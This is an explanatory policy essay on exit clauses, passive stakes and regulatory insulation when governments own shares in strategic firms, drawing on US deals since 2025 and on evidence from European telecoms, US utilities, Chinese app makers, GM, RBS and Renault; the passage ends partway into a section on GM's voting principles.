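# Exit clauses and sunset design for state stakes in strategic technology firms

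## Why governments own shares in firms they also regulate

Many governments own shares in private companies, and some of those companies make products that the same governments license, test or restrict. States have bought into failing banks, arms makers, miners and chip firms. A government with such a stake gains when the company prospers, but its regulators may have to make decisions that cost the company money. Legislators and deal lawyers have tried to limit or end these holdings through methods such as non-voting shares, vetoes in place of ownership, trusts, and deadlines for selling. How well these methods work depends first on exactly what the state has bought.

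### What a share carries

A share is a unit of ownership in a company that usually carries economic and voting rights. Economic rights are claims on dividends, sale proceeds and gains in value. Voting rights are the power to elect directors and to approve or block major decisions, such as a merger. A government with 10 percent of the shares has a claim on a tenth of the company's profits and assets, though most deals are much more complex, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

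Much of the complexity arises because a state can hold economic rights and control rights separately. It can own shares that carry full economic rights but no votes. It can also own a golden share, which often has almost no economic value but lets the state veto specified decisions. The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025.

Preferred shares are more like a loan than common shares are. The company pays preferred shareholders before common shareholders, usually at a fixed rate, and preferred shareholders get few or no votes. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* that the stock carries a 7 percent dividend, or $28 million a year on the full amount, and a right to convert it into common stock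 at $30.03 a share.

The Pentagon also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price until a set date. It covers 11,201,659 MP Materials shares, again at $30.03. If the market price were $40, the Pentagon could buy at $30.03 and gain $9.97 per share, or about $112 million in total. If the price were $25, it would not use the warrant and would lose nothing. A warrant therefore gives the state an interest in a rising share price before it owns any shares.

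Some warrants are almost the same as free stock. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* reports that the Pentagon has a ten-year option to buy a further 3.75 percent of Trilogy Metals, a company with mines in Alaska, at one cent a share. Part of that warrant takes effect only if someone builds the Ambler Road, which would make the mines easier to reach.

### Owner, regulator, customer, lender, promoter

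A state can reasonably act as an owner, customer, lender, promoter and overseer of companies, but difficulties begin when it takes on several of these roles with the same company. As an owner, it wants the company to be worth more. As a customer, it wants good products at a low price, and as a lender, it wants its money back on time. As a promoter, it wants the industry to grow and tries to bring in other investors. As an overseer, it tests, licenses, investigates or restricts firms or their products, and is supposed to do so without regard to what the firms are worth.

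The Pentagon is both a shareholder in MP Materials and its customer. Its July 2025 agreement obliges it to buy all of the company's magnets for ten years, above a fixed price floor. An ordinary buyer would push the price down, but the floor the Pentagon pays supports the value of its own stock. There is a decent argument for the arrangement, since a new producer may not survive without a guaranteed price. Still, outsiders cannot easily tell from the contract whether the Pentagon agreed to the floor as a customer or as a shareholder.

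A government can also lend to a firm through one department and own shares in it through another. Vulcan Elements, a startup that makes rare-earth magnets, received a $620 million loan from the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital and $50 million from the Commerce Department under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. According to Washington Examiner's *List*, the Pentagon took warrants and Commerce took $50 million of equity. This gives the government two different interests in the firm, because lenders generally prefer caution while shareholders can favour more risk.

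The US government's role as promoter is clearest at GlobalFoundries, a US chip manufacturer, where it helped arrange foreign capital and took shares in the firm. Under a US–Japan plan announced on 14 October 2026, Japan will provide up to $21 billion to finance two new plants in New York State, and the US Commerce Department will receive about 4 percent of the company. GlobalFoundries' chief executive said the US government's holding would rise from about 3 percent to about 7 percent.

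The Commerce Department, which holds shares in chip makers, also licenses exports of advanced chips, so it decides where some of those companies may sell. Mining raises the same problem. In a letter that the Senate Energy Committee published, lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to examine how the government manages conflicts between its roles as investor and regulator in mining firms. They complained that agencies have waived disclosure rules that normally require public mining companies to demonstrate commercial viability. Such a waiver might speed up a useful mine, but it also exempts a company in which the government is investing from a test that ordinary investors would want it to pass.

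### Reasons for buying in

The oldest of the usual reasons, at least in the United States, is to rescue firms in trouble. Henagan (2026) writes in *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* that over the past seventy-five years the government has held ownership interests in private companies mostly in response to economic crises. The best-known modern case is the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion rescue fund that Congress created in October 2008. A rescue stake at least has a natural end point, because the reason for holding it disappears once the firm can survive without help.

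National security reasons for owning shares have no natural end. China tightened its export controls on rare earths in April and October 2025, and the US government responded by investing in mining and processing companies outside China's control. *The Shareholder State* (Crebo-Rediker, 2026) argues for equity over loans or grants in these investments. Loans suit companies with predictable cash flows, but a young processing firm may have no revenue. Grants suit research and first-of-a-kind facilities, but a large grant to one company can hand too much value to its existing shareholders. Equity has no repayment date and lets the firm absorb losses. Crebo-Rediker acknowledges, however, that companies without state money must now compete against companies that have it.

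Governments also buy shares so that the public can share in the gains. Government purchasing, cheap finance and price protection can all raise a company's value, and Crebo-Rediker argues that private shareholders should not keep all of an increase that taxpayers took risks to create. Taxpayers must then accept losses as well. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, went further and called the stakes "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a state-owned fund that invests for the public. Of the three reasons, this one conflicts most with independent oversight, because a state that invests for a return needs the shares to do well. A state that bought them for security could in principle accept a fall in the share price if the factory kept running.

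Critics doubt that any of these reasons fully explains the recent American deals. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) describes them as bids for control rather than rescues, and as lacking an exit strategy. "Control" fits the veto at U.S. Steel better than the four research awards that Commerce announced in October 2026, each conditional on "a minority, non-controlling, non-voting equity stake". The criticism about exits is harder to answer, since Crebo-Rediker, who supports the use of equity, also finds that the government began acquiring stakes before it had a coherent framework for disposing of them.

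### Exit clauses, sunsets and divestment schedules

An exit clause sets out how, when or on what event the state gives up its stake or its special rights. In its deal with Westinghouse, the nuclear power company, the US government secured the right to force a stock-market listing if the company's value passes $30 billion. A listing would create a market in which the state could sell its stake but would not oblige it to sell, so this is a fairly weak exit clause. It may never take effect if the valuation doesn't reach $30 billion.

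A sunset is a date on which a power or a holding ends unless someone renews it. The Pentagon's option on Trilogy Metals is a small example. Its right to buy shares lapses after ten years, even if officials at the time want to keep it, though the Pentagon would keep any shares it had already bought. With a sunset, officials who want to keep a power have to act, and perhaps explain why, whereas under an open-ended arrangement whoever wants to end it has to act.

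A divestment schedule requires the state to sell by set dates or in set portions. For example, Congress could tell Commerce to sell a quarter of a holding every year for four years. A schedule appeals to people worried about oversight because it leaves officials the least room to wait for a better price, but that is also its main drawback for anyone concerned with the return.

Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* treats a predetermined exit strategy as one of four tests for any government equity investment, alongside legal authority, a clear purpose, and whether another tool would serve that purpose better. Setting the exit in advance matters because, once the state owns the shares, the officials who decide on the exit also have an investment to protect.

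### The US portfolio since January 2025

The latest totals available in December 2026 date from late October. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that maintains the fullest public tracker, counts 43 deals. It puts the money involved at about $30 billion, according to *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), an account of a Wall Street Journal report by the Chinese financial site 金融界. The libertarian Cato Institute counts 40 companies. *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026) gave that figure on 23 October, and Klaassen was still using it on 19 November.

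Ehsan attributes the gap to the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the government's development bank. The Council includes the bank's deals, but Cato leaves them out because Congress expressly authorised the bank in 2018 to buy minority stakes. This cannot fully explain a gap of only three, because the Council had already recorded six DFC deals by July. The Council also counts deals, whereas Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* lists each company once, however many awards it has received or agencies it has dealt with, and includes golden shares and unexercised warrants.

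For the split between departments, the Council's 30 July update is the clearest guide. Hillman (2026), in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, recorded 37 deals worth $27.6 billion at that point:

| Department or agency | Deals announced by 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commerce | 24 |
| Defense | 7 |
| Development Finance Corporation | 6 |
| Energy | 2 |

The column adds up to 39 because some deals, like the one with Vulcan Elements, involve more than one agency. Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake* estimates that chips and critical minerals made up more than 80 percent of the value. The dominant holding is the 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel that the government agreed to buy for about $8.9 billion in August 2025. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge will hear a case over that stake on 10 December.

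All of these totals, including the 43 and the 40, cover announced deals, and the parties have probably completed far fewer. Four October research awards, worth $389 million in total, brought Cato's count to 40, but Commerce had signed only letters of intent, which come before a final agreement. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) describes nine quantum-computing deals from a single week as closer to term sheets, or outlines of a deal, than to contracts. Even the Intel deal is not quite finished, because Commerce received roughly two-thirds of the shares at closing and a third party holds the rest until Intel meets milestones in a Pentagon chip programme.

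Announcements also explain much of the recent growth. The Council's total rose from 30 deals to 37 between the two counts published in late July, and all seven new deals were Commerce's. *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported on 31 July that the department planned to require equity from seven companies before funding them. These are very likely the same seven. *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* (Smitson, 2026) put Cato's count at 34 on 2 October, and it reached 40 three weeks later. Most of the newer deals are small compared with Intel's, so the number of firms in which the state may become a shareholder is growing much faster than the amount of money involved.

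### No public ledger

Think tanks count the holdings because no agency publishes an official list. Roytburg found the holdings scattered across the four agencies, with no consolidated record, and a Treasury spokesperson said that agencies report equity interests "in different ways" depending on the legal authority behind each one. Only the DFC has clear statutory authority to own equity. The other three have relied on powers that Congress gave them for other purposes.

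Intel's securities filings name the Commerce Department as a shareholder and set out the terms. Private companies such as Vulcan Elements make no such public filings, so outsiders must rely on what the government or the company chooses to announce. The federal budget does not fill this gap, because its rules treat a share purchase as spending and provide very little means of recording what comes back, so no budget document shows that the Intel stake has multiplied in value. Federal law requires agencies to report their spending to a public website, USAspending.gov, as GAO notes in testimony to Congress, but there is no equivalent for shareholdings.

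In 2008, by contrast, Congress gave TARP a special inspector general who reported every quarter, a congressional oversight panel and standing GAO audits. Even so, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what the recipients did with the money.

The lack of a list of state shareholdings mostly makes it harder for outsiders, such as competitors, journalists and members of Congress, to check whether a lenient ruling happened to protect a public investment. A regulator who does not know that the state owns part of a firm cannot favour it for that reason, but departments announce their own deals, often loudly, and their officials know what they have bought.

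Such checks may soon matter for AI developers too. The Congressional Research Service (2026) sets out the issues that government stakes in private AI firms would raise, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* discusses one candidate. A government that owned part of such a company would profit from its products and also have to judge whether they were safe to release. Which limits on state ownership, if any, would prevent the state's interests as an owner from influencing the people who make that judgment?

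## How owning a firm can bend the oversight of it

The most important standard here for judging a limit on state ownership is insulation. Oversight is insulated when the agency that regulates the firm would make the same decisions if the state had no stake in it.

A regulator should treat a part-owned firm the same way it would if the state held no shares, and this applies to more than the final verdict. A regulator fails this test if it would have ruled in March but waits until the state has sold its shares in June, or if it never opens an investigation it would otherwise have opened. It also fails if it treats the firm more harshly to prove that it has no favourites.

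An insulated agency, meaning one that ignores the state's shares in a firm, can still regulate badly because it lacks money, expertise or courage. Insulation also differs from legal independence. Fixed terms for commissioners may help to produce it, but they don't guarantee it when officials are timid, and stubborn officials can manage without them. Researchers can't observe insulation directly, because no regulator judges the same firm both with and without a state shareholder. They have to compare firms that have state shareholders with firms that don't, or stronger regulators with weaker ones.

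### A ruling that costs the state $2 billion

Suppose the state owns 10 percent of a firm worth $500 billion, so that its holding is worth $50 billion. The oversight body is about to order an expensive safety change, and the order would cut the firm's value by 4 percent, or $20 billion. The state's share of that loss is:

0.10 × 0.04 × $500 billion = $2 billion

Votes do not enter into the sum, so the state loses $2 billion even if its shares are non-voting.

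A loss of this size would not change every decision. Suppose the regulator weighs costs against benefits and counts the firm's whole $20 billion loss as a cost. It should then issue the order if the order would prevent more than $20 billion of harm. An official who adds the state's $2 billion share as a separate loss to the public counts it twice, and will issue the order only if it would prevent more than $22 billion of harm. Ownership therefore changes the outcome only when the order would prevent between $20 billion and $22 billion of harm.

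But estimates of the harm from a new product are often wrong by much more than 10 percent, so an official who would prefer a lower estimate can probably find a defensible one. Some laws also tell regulators to consider only safety, and giving the $2 billion any weight would depart from those laws.

### Five routes from the shares to the ruling

Owning shares in a firm can bend the state's oversight of it only if the shares give the state an interest or a power it would otherwise lack, that interest or power reaches the people who make the ruling, and those people respond to it. This could happen through votes, money, information, a shared superior or the timing of sales, though each route depends on a premise that a sceptic can dispute.

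Votes let the state help choose a firm's directors, who decide how much the firm spends on safety, what it tells inspectors and whether it fights a ruling in court. A regulator that finds serious failings at the firm is then also criticising people its own government helped to appoint. States do use their votes for their own ends. *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the French government, which temporarily raised its stake in Renault in 2015 to block governance reforms. But votes affect the regulator only indirectly, through the firm, and a holder of 10 percent rarely decides a vote alone. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' legal liability, points out that a government with a stake as large as the one in Intel could still matter if it sided with management in a contest over directors, pay or takeover defences.

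In the worked example, the state's financial interest in the firm could weaken its oversight. I think the money is much more likely to sway a minister who has announced the investment and boasts about its gains than a junior safety inspector, who never sees any of the $2 billion because it belongs to the Treasury. Owning shares differs from taxing profits because it gives the state a reason to favor one firm over its competitors. The US government's 21 percent tax on corporate profits already gives it a larger financial interest in most profitable companies than a 10 percent shareholding would, and few people think that this corrupts their regulators. But if a lenient ruling helps one firm take customers from a rival, total tax receipts hardly change, while a state that owns shares only in the first firm gains.

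Information can travel in both directions between a firm and the office that holds its shares. The firm may learn when inspectors are coming, and the office may learn of an unpublished investigation before it decides whether to sell. According to research that Lin and colleagues review, local state-owned coal mines in China often had advance notice of inspections and used it to suspend production and hide safety violations. Leaks can also happen without a state shareholding, since private firms cultivate friendly officials too. But a shareholding gives officials a legitimate reason to be in regular contact with the firm, which makes an improper tip harder to notice.

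A shared superior matters even if the ownership office and the regulator never speak. One minister or president may appoint the heads of both, as happens inside the US Commerce Department, which holds shares in chip makers and licenses chip exports. Hou and Moore, whose 2010 study is also in the review by Lin and colleagues, found that Chinese firms with more state ownership faced fewer penalties for financial fraud, and attributed this to the common political hierarchy above the firms and their regulators. Nobody has to give an order, because junior officials may assume that a state-owned firm is protected. Much of this problem would remain if the state sold its shares, because a president can pressure a regulator on behalf of any firm, including a donor's company in which the state owns nothing. But ownership adds a motive, since the superior wants the state's investment to look like a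 success.

A state that plans to sell its stake wants a high price on the day, so it has a reason to delay rulings that would lower the price. In the example, it receives $50 billion if it sells before the safety order and $48 billion if it sells afterwards, so delaying the order by a few months is worth $2 billion. Governments that privatised their telephone companies faced a similar temptation to hold back competition until they had sold the last shares. In their 2006 study of European telephone charges, Edwards and Waverman repeat a remark attributed to Michael Beesley, an adviser on British telecom reform in the 1980s, that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization". But buyers who expect a tough ruling will already offer less, so the state gains from delay only if it knows something the buyers don't, as it may well when safety investigations are unpublished.

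Closing one of these routes does little to close the others. A state without votes still stands to lose $2 billion, and one with no financial interest left may still share a superior with the regulator.

### Telephone charges in Europe

The best direct evidence on whether state ownership affects regulators' decisions comes from Edwards and Waverman's study of the charges that new telephone companies pay the old national company to deliver calls to its customers. High charges help the old company, and in many European countries around 2000 the state still owned much of it.

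They collected these charges for the 15 countries then in the European Union from 1997 to 2003, which gave 101 observations. The average charge was 1.07 eurocents a minute for a three-minute call at peak times. They also scored each country's telecom regulator on 12 formal features that bear on its independence from government, each worth up to one point. These included whether its members had fixed terms, where its money came from and whether it shared its functions with a ministry.

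With a regulator of average independence, the charge was 0.46 eurocents higher for a fully state-owned company than for a fully private one. The estimate fell to 0.38 eurocents with a statistical method meant to account for hidden differences between countries. Even the lower figure is more than a third of the average charge. Each additional point of independence reduced the state-owned company's advantage by 0.20 eurocents on the first method and 0.34 on the second, so one or two more formal protections could remove most of it. Where the state owned no shares, independence made little or no difference to the charge.

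This last result makes the study especially relevant to insulation, because if independent regulators simply preferred lower charges, independence should have lowered them for private companies too. The pattern is consistent with governments pushing charges up where they owned shares and independent regulators resisting.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers. The ownership effect rests mostly on comparisons between countries, because too little changed within each country to isolate it there. The score also measures written rules, and Britain scored below average even though most experts regarded its regulator as the European benchmark. The average state holding was 41 percent, and few countries in the sample had holdings as small as 10 percent, for which the same straight-line relationship implies an advantage of only about 0.04 eurocents. Telephone charges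 also go directly into a company's revenue, so the temptation to favour the firm was unusually direct. A safety decision is usually more uncertain, which might weaken the temptation or make it easier to hide.

### Public power plants and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares the enforcement of two American environmental laws at public and private facilities. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and the Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. The comparison is useful because a public hospital and a private one do much the same work under the same rules.

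| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in general | about 9% more likely | yes |
| "High-priority" air violator | about 20% more likely | yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | yes |
| Any punitive measure for an air violation | about 1% less likely | no |
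| Fine for an air violation | about 20% less likely | yes |
| Formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | no |

The evidence that public bodies broke the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators went easy on them. Only the gap in fines is both large and statistically clear. Konisky and Teodoro attribute the violations partly to money, because a private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to customers, while a public one needs political approval. They attribute the leniency to regulators weighing two facts: a fine on a city's water department falls on the residents the regulator is meant to protect, and the city is more likely than a company to get the penalty overturned.

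The study applies only loosely to state shareholdings, though it is often cited as evidence of what happens when the state regulates what it owns. Public agencies owned these facilities outright, and nearly all of the public water utilities belonged to local governments, while federal and state officials enforced the law. A federal inspector who spared a city's waterworks did not save the federal government any money. The gap in fines is therefore weak evidence on whether a financial interest softens enforcement. It does suggest that officials hesitate to punish other parts of government even without a financial reason, so removing the financial interest may not be enough to prevent leniency. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against reading the results as a simple argument for privatisation,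 which can bring its own loss of accountability.

### Small stakes in Chinese app makers

Most of the recent American holdings are minority stakes, and Lin and colleagues come closest to studying stakes of that kind. They tracked more than 6,000 of China's most downloaded mobile apps monthly and counted security weaknesses before and after the country's 2016 Cybersecurity Law. They used national business records to work out how much of each developer the state owned, including small and indirect holdings. They then compared how much apps with different kinds of owner improved after the law.

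Compared with purely private firms, firms with substantial state ownership improved the security of their apps by about 5 to 7 percent more, and firms with minor state ownership by about 2 to 3 percent less. One proposed explanation is that regulatory leniency and political control both grow with the state's share, but at different speeds. Regulators gradually become more lenient as the interests of the firm and the government converge. Political control stays weak while the state is a small shareholder, then jumps once the state dominates and can appoint the managers. A firm with a small state stake can therefore get some leniency from the regulator while the state has little control over it.

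If this pattern holds elsewhere, a 10 percent stake is in an awkward range. But the differences were small and appeared only where the cost of complying and the risk of punishment were both moderate. The study also measured what firms did rather than what regulators decided, so leniency is an inference. It attributes the mechanism to the state's double role and argues that it does not depend on authoritarian government. That is plausible, but data from one country cannot show it.

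Officials also seem to favour state-owned organisations when they award funding. *Does State-Ownership Bias Government Support?* compares more than 1,600 German hospitals eligible for stimulus money in 2009 and finds that public hospitals received substantially more than private ones, a gap that the hospitals' observable characteristics cannot explain. Giving a hospital a grant differs from excusing it from a safety rule, but both decisions require officials to treat state-owned and private organisations alike.

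### General Motors under Treasury ownership

The US Treasury became a large shareholder in General Motors (GM) during the carmaker's 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013. Within months, GM was recalling cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which could affect the airbags. The Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* (2014) put the number at 2.2 million vehicles by the end of March. The car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had received complaints for years, which raises the question of whether it had gone easy on a company that the government held a stake in.

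The case for suspecting that government ownership affected oversight of GM rests mainly on events in 2010. That year NHTSA told Congressman Barney Frank it had "insufficient evidence" to open a defect investigation into stalling in GM's Chevrolet Cobalt, although several people had already died. The Fiscal Times' *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (2014), an opinion column, contrasts this with the penalty the agency imposed on GM's competitor Toyota while the government owned GM. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reports that when a reporter asked Attorney General Eric Holder whether ownership had affected the regulators' response, he answered, "I'm not sure that is necessarily true."

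The dates weaken the suspicion. Complaints about the Cobalt began to reach NHTSA in 2003, and Reason's *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think*, which is critical of the bailout, notes that the agency knew of possible airbag problems in 2007 and opened no formal investigation then either. The Treasury owned no GM shares in 2007, so the same agency had made the same choice about the same company before the state had a stake. That is about as close as history comes to the comparison needed to judge insulation. The comparison is still imperfect, because more complaints and deaths had accumulated by 2010 and a refusal that was reasonable in 2007 might have been harder to justify three years later.

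Nobody appears to have published a statistical test of how NHTSA treated GM while the Treasury owned shares in it. Such a test looks feasible, since *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) compiles a data set of the agency's defect investigations, with their opening and closing dates. A researcher could measure how often complaints about GM cars led to an investigation before 2009, during Treasury ownership and after 2013, and compare the changes with those at Ford or Honda, in which the Treasury held no stake. A drop at GM alone between 2009 and 2013 would be decent evidence of leniency.

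Government ownership did some damage even if NHTSA behaved perfectly. While the Treasury still held its shares, Brookings' *Capture by Main Street* observed that the government had a credibility problem if it blamed Toyota alone, because it owned Toyota's major competitor. Even an honest regulator will find its next decision harder to enforce if nobody believes the last one was honest.

### The case for wanting the state inside

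There is a serious argument that insulation is the wrong goal. An owner with a board seat can see test results, budgets and internal disagreements before a product goes on sale, whereas a regulator mostly sees what the law obliges a firm to disclose, often after something has gone wrong. A regulator can fine a firm or forbid a product, but an owner can replace the chief executive or move money into safety work without waiting for a new law. That could be a large advantage when a technology changes faster than the law.

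The state's incentives may also be better than a private shareholder's. In the worked example, the safety order costs the state $2 billion as a shareholder. Suppose the order would prevent $25 billion of harm, a tenth of which would have fallen on public hospitals and emergency services. The state then saves $2.5 billion, more than it loses on its shares, whereas a private investor with the same 10 percent stake only loses $2 billion. On this view, a state owner is less likely than a private one to resist a justified order.

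Some evidence from China supports this. The strongly state-owned app makers improved more than private ones, and Lin and colleagues think this is partly because politically appointed managers risk their careers if they ignore the government's priorities. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (2025) reports that a system in which the state held individual executives of its firms to account made environmental violations less likely and less frequent at firms whose largest shareholder held a below-median share.

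I think this argument works well for controlling stakes but poorly for most of the stakes the US government has been buying. The benefits come from appointing managers, reading board papers and dismissing people. A state that holds 10 percent and gives up its votes has none of those powers but keeps its $2 billion interest. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) warns of a version of this problem, in which an owner who is too passive or distant can weaken a firm's incentives to act in the public interest.

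Control has its own difficulty because managers comply with whatever the government wants most at the time. China's government wanted better cybersecurity. Brazil's wanted cheap fuel, and the state-controlled oil company Petrobras received lenient regulation in return for keeping prices low, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite. If a government's priority is to release a product before a foreign competitor does, a powerful state owner would probably push for speed, and a regulator that followed the owner's priorities would be least useful when people needed it most. Legislators can also give inspectors the right to see test results and internal documents without the state buying any shares. Passing such a law takes political effort and may be slower than a share purchase, but it gives the regulator the information without spending the $2 billion.

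### Separating the owner from the regulator

On 3 May 2024, ministers of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted the current version of the main international standard on state-owned firms. It recommends "a clear separation" between the state's ownership function and any other function that affects the markets where state-owned firms operate, especially regulation and policy-making. According to an explanatory note, a state with all of these roles is both a major player in the market and its arbitrator. The note therefore advises that the offices that regulate an industry should not own firms in it.

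The OECD also wants governments to separate the ownership office from any agency that is a customer or main supplier of the firm. The Pentagon does not meet that standard because it is both a shareholder and a customer of MP Materials. Under other guidelines, the state should not exempt its firms from laws or their enforcement, and politicians who can materially influence a firm's operating conditions should not sit on its board.

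Much of this may not apply to the American portfolio. The guidelines are not binding, and they cover firms that the state owns or controls. A minority stake counts only if something else, such as a shareholders' agreement or a sufficiently strong golden share, gives the state effective control. The U.S. Steel veto might qualify, but Intel probably does not. The guidelines also normally exclude firms that a state holds for "a limited and well-defined duration" after a bankruptcy or similar process. That description fits poorly with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which have been under federal control since 2008. A government can therefore own a tenth of a company and regulate it closely without falling under the guidelines, even though the financial conflict in the worked example does not depend on control.

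It is also easier to create separate offices formally than to keep them separate in practice. OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024), a survey of national practice, finds that state firms usually face much the same regulation and taxes as other firms but often still enjoy special advantages. Separating two offices should hinder the flow of information and instructions between them, but it can do little to limit the influence of a president who appoints the heads of both.

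In the United States, members of Congress have begun to ask whether any such separation exists. The request to the GAO about mining companies came on 7 August 2026 from Senator Martin Heinrich and Representative Jared Huffman, the senior minority-party members of the Senate and House committees that oversee public lands. Many of the planned mines are on federal land, so the government both invests in the mine and decides whether the mine may use the land. Their letter, which the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee published, calls this "an inherent conflict of interest".

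Heinrich and Huffman ask what safeguards the Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service, which manage much of this land, have set up to handle conflicts over permits, and how those safeguards are working. They also ask what role the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that coordinates energy policy, plays in vetting investments before the government makes them, and what controls it has against fraud and conflicts of interest. Buying foreign minerals for Project Vault, a federally financed stockpile that relies on imports, may affect the value of the American mines in which the government has invested, and the lawmakers ask whether anyone is coordinating these decisions.

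The GAO can establish fairly easily whether written safeguards exist and whether officials follow them. It is harder to find out whether agencies would have made the same permit decisions if the government had owned no shares. The auditors could start by comparing mines in which the government has a stake with similar mines in which it has none, looking at how long agencies take to decide and how often they attach costly environmental conditions.

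## Non-voting shares and promises about how to vote

The most obvious way to limit a state's influence over a firm it partly owns is to limit its votes. A passive stake is a shareholding whose owner has given up, or promised not to use, most influence over the firm. Governments and companies call four different arrangements "passive". The state may own shares with no vote. It may own shares that gain a vote if a certain event happens, such as a missed dividend. It may own voting shares but accept a cap on the votes it can use. Or it may keep all its votes and make a voting pledge, a contract to cast them in a set way, usually as the board recommends.

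A state with non-voting shares cannot affect a contest between a firm's managers and its other shareholders, whereas a state that has promised to vote with the board must side with the managers.

### Shares without votes at Royal Bank of Scotland

By late 2009 the British government owned about 70 percent of the ordinary shares of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which it had rescued the year before. In December the government invested another £25.5 billion and received 51 billion "B shares". These carried almost no votes, so its share of the votes stayed at about 70 percent while its economic interest in the bank rose to about 84 percent.

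The government took non-voting B shares mainly because of British listing rules, and keeping bank regulators independent had little to do with the choice. Under these rules, outside investors were expected to hold at least a quarter of a listed company's shares, and ordinary shares would have taken the government past 75 percent. The government could convert the B shares into ordinary shares if it stayed under that limit. It converted all of them in October 2015, after selling some of its ordinary shares.

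The B shares made the government's conflict of interest worse. A ruling that cut the bank's value by £1 billion would have cost the government about £700 million before it bought them and about £840 million afterwards. Non-voting shares limit a state's influence only if it takes them instead of voting shares, and even then they don't reduce its financial interest.

### Votes that depend on an event

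In October 2008 the US Treasury began to buy preferred shares in banks with money from TARP, the rescue fund. It eventually invested about $205 billion in 707 institutions. The shares paid a dividend that rose after five years, and the Treasury could vote them only on changes that threatened its own position, such as a new class of shares that would rank ahead of its own. It also received warrants in many of the banks, and agreed not to vote any common shares it bought with them.

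If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, in a row or not, the Treasury could elect two directors. It first used this right in July 2011, at First Banks in Missouri and Royal Bancshares of Pennsylvania. Its nominees were not government employees and owed the bank the same duties as any other director. Two seats rarely make a majority, so even then the Treasury could influence the board but usually could not control it.

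This design's weakness was its trigger. Bank supervisors often tell a struggling bank to stop paying dividends so that it keeps more capital. If such an order lasted six quarters, the Treasury would gain two seats on the board, so a supervisor's decision could increase the state's power as an owner. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of these supervisors, is part of the Treasury, although federal law bars the Treasury secretary from intervening in its enforcement cases. A better trigger would be an event that the firm's regulator cannot cause.

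Japan used a stronger version at Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. The government invested ¥100 billion through an agency of the industry ministry and became the largest shareholder, but it has only about a tenth of the votes because most of its shares are non-voting. It can convert those shares into voting shares if the company gets into serious trouble, and it also holds a golden share.

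The American banks knew the worst outcome was two unwelcome directors. Rapidus's managers have more to fear, because conversion could raise the state's votes far above a tenth. They have good reason to do what the industry ministry wants long before it converts its shares, especially since the ministry also pays the subsidies the company depends on. A state's current share of the votes can therefore badly understate its influence.

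### A cap on France's votes at Renault

A French law of 2014 doubles the votes of shares that an investor has held for at least two years, unless two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting reject the change. Renault's board wanted to opt out. The French state, which owned 15 percent of the carmaker, bought almost 5 percent more shortly before the meeting in April 2015, and the opt-out failed. Renault's Japanese partner Nissan objected strongly because it also owned 15 percent of Renault but had no votes.

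Under a settlement in December 2015, France kept its double votes but agreed to cast no more than 17.9 percent of the votes on most ordinary matters, or 20 percent if turnout was unusually high. It could still use all its votes on some important decisions. It sold the extra shares in 2017.

The cap stopped the state from dominating routine shareholder meetings, as Nissan wanted, but the state could still influence Renault's biggest decisions. When Fiat Chrysler proposed a merger with Renault in May 2019, French ministers set conditions on jobs and factories, and the state's representative on the board asked for more time. Fiat Chrysler withdrew in June and blamed political conditions in France. The cap never applied because shareholders never voted on the merger.

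A cap on the state's votes is even less relevant to how regulators behave. In 2016 the Financial Times reported claims by members of a French government commission on diesel emissions that its published report had left out findings about Renault. The environment minister, Ségolène Royal, denied hiding anything, and the state's consumer-protection authority later referred Renault to prosecutors. The evidence of favouritism is therefore mixed, but officials would not have needed the state's votes to protect Renault.

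### The Treasury's promises at General Motors

The US Treasury owned about 61 percent of the new General Motors that emerged from bankruptcy in July 2009. Its shares carried full voting rights, so it could have decided any ordinary shareholder vote alone. The Obama administration instead published principles under which it would vote only on core matters such as the choice of directors and major transactions, put no government employees on the board, stay out of daily management and sell as soon as practicable.

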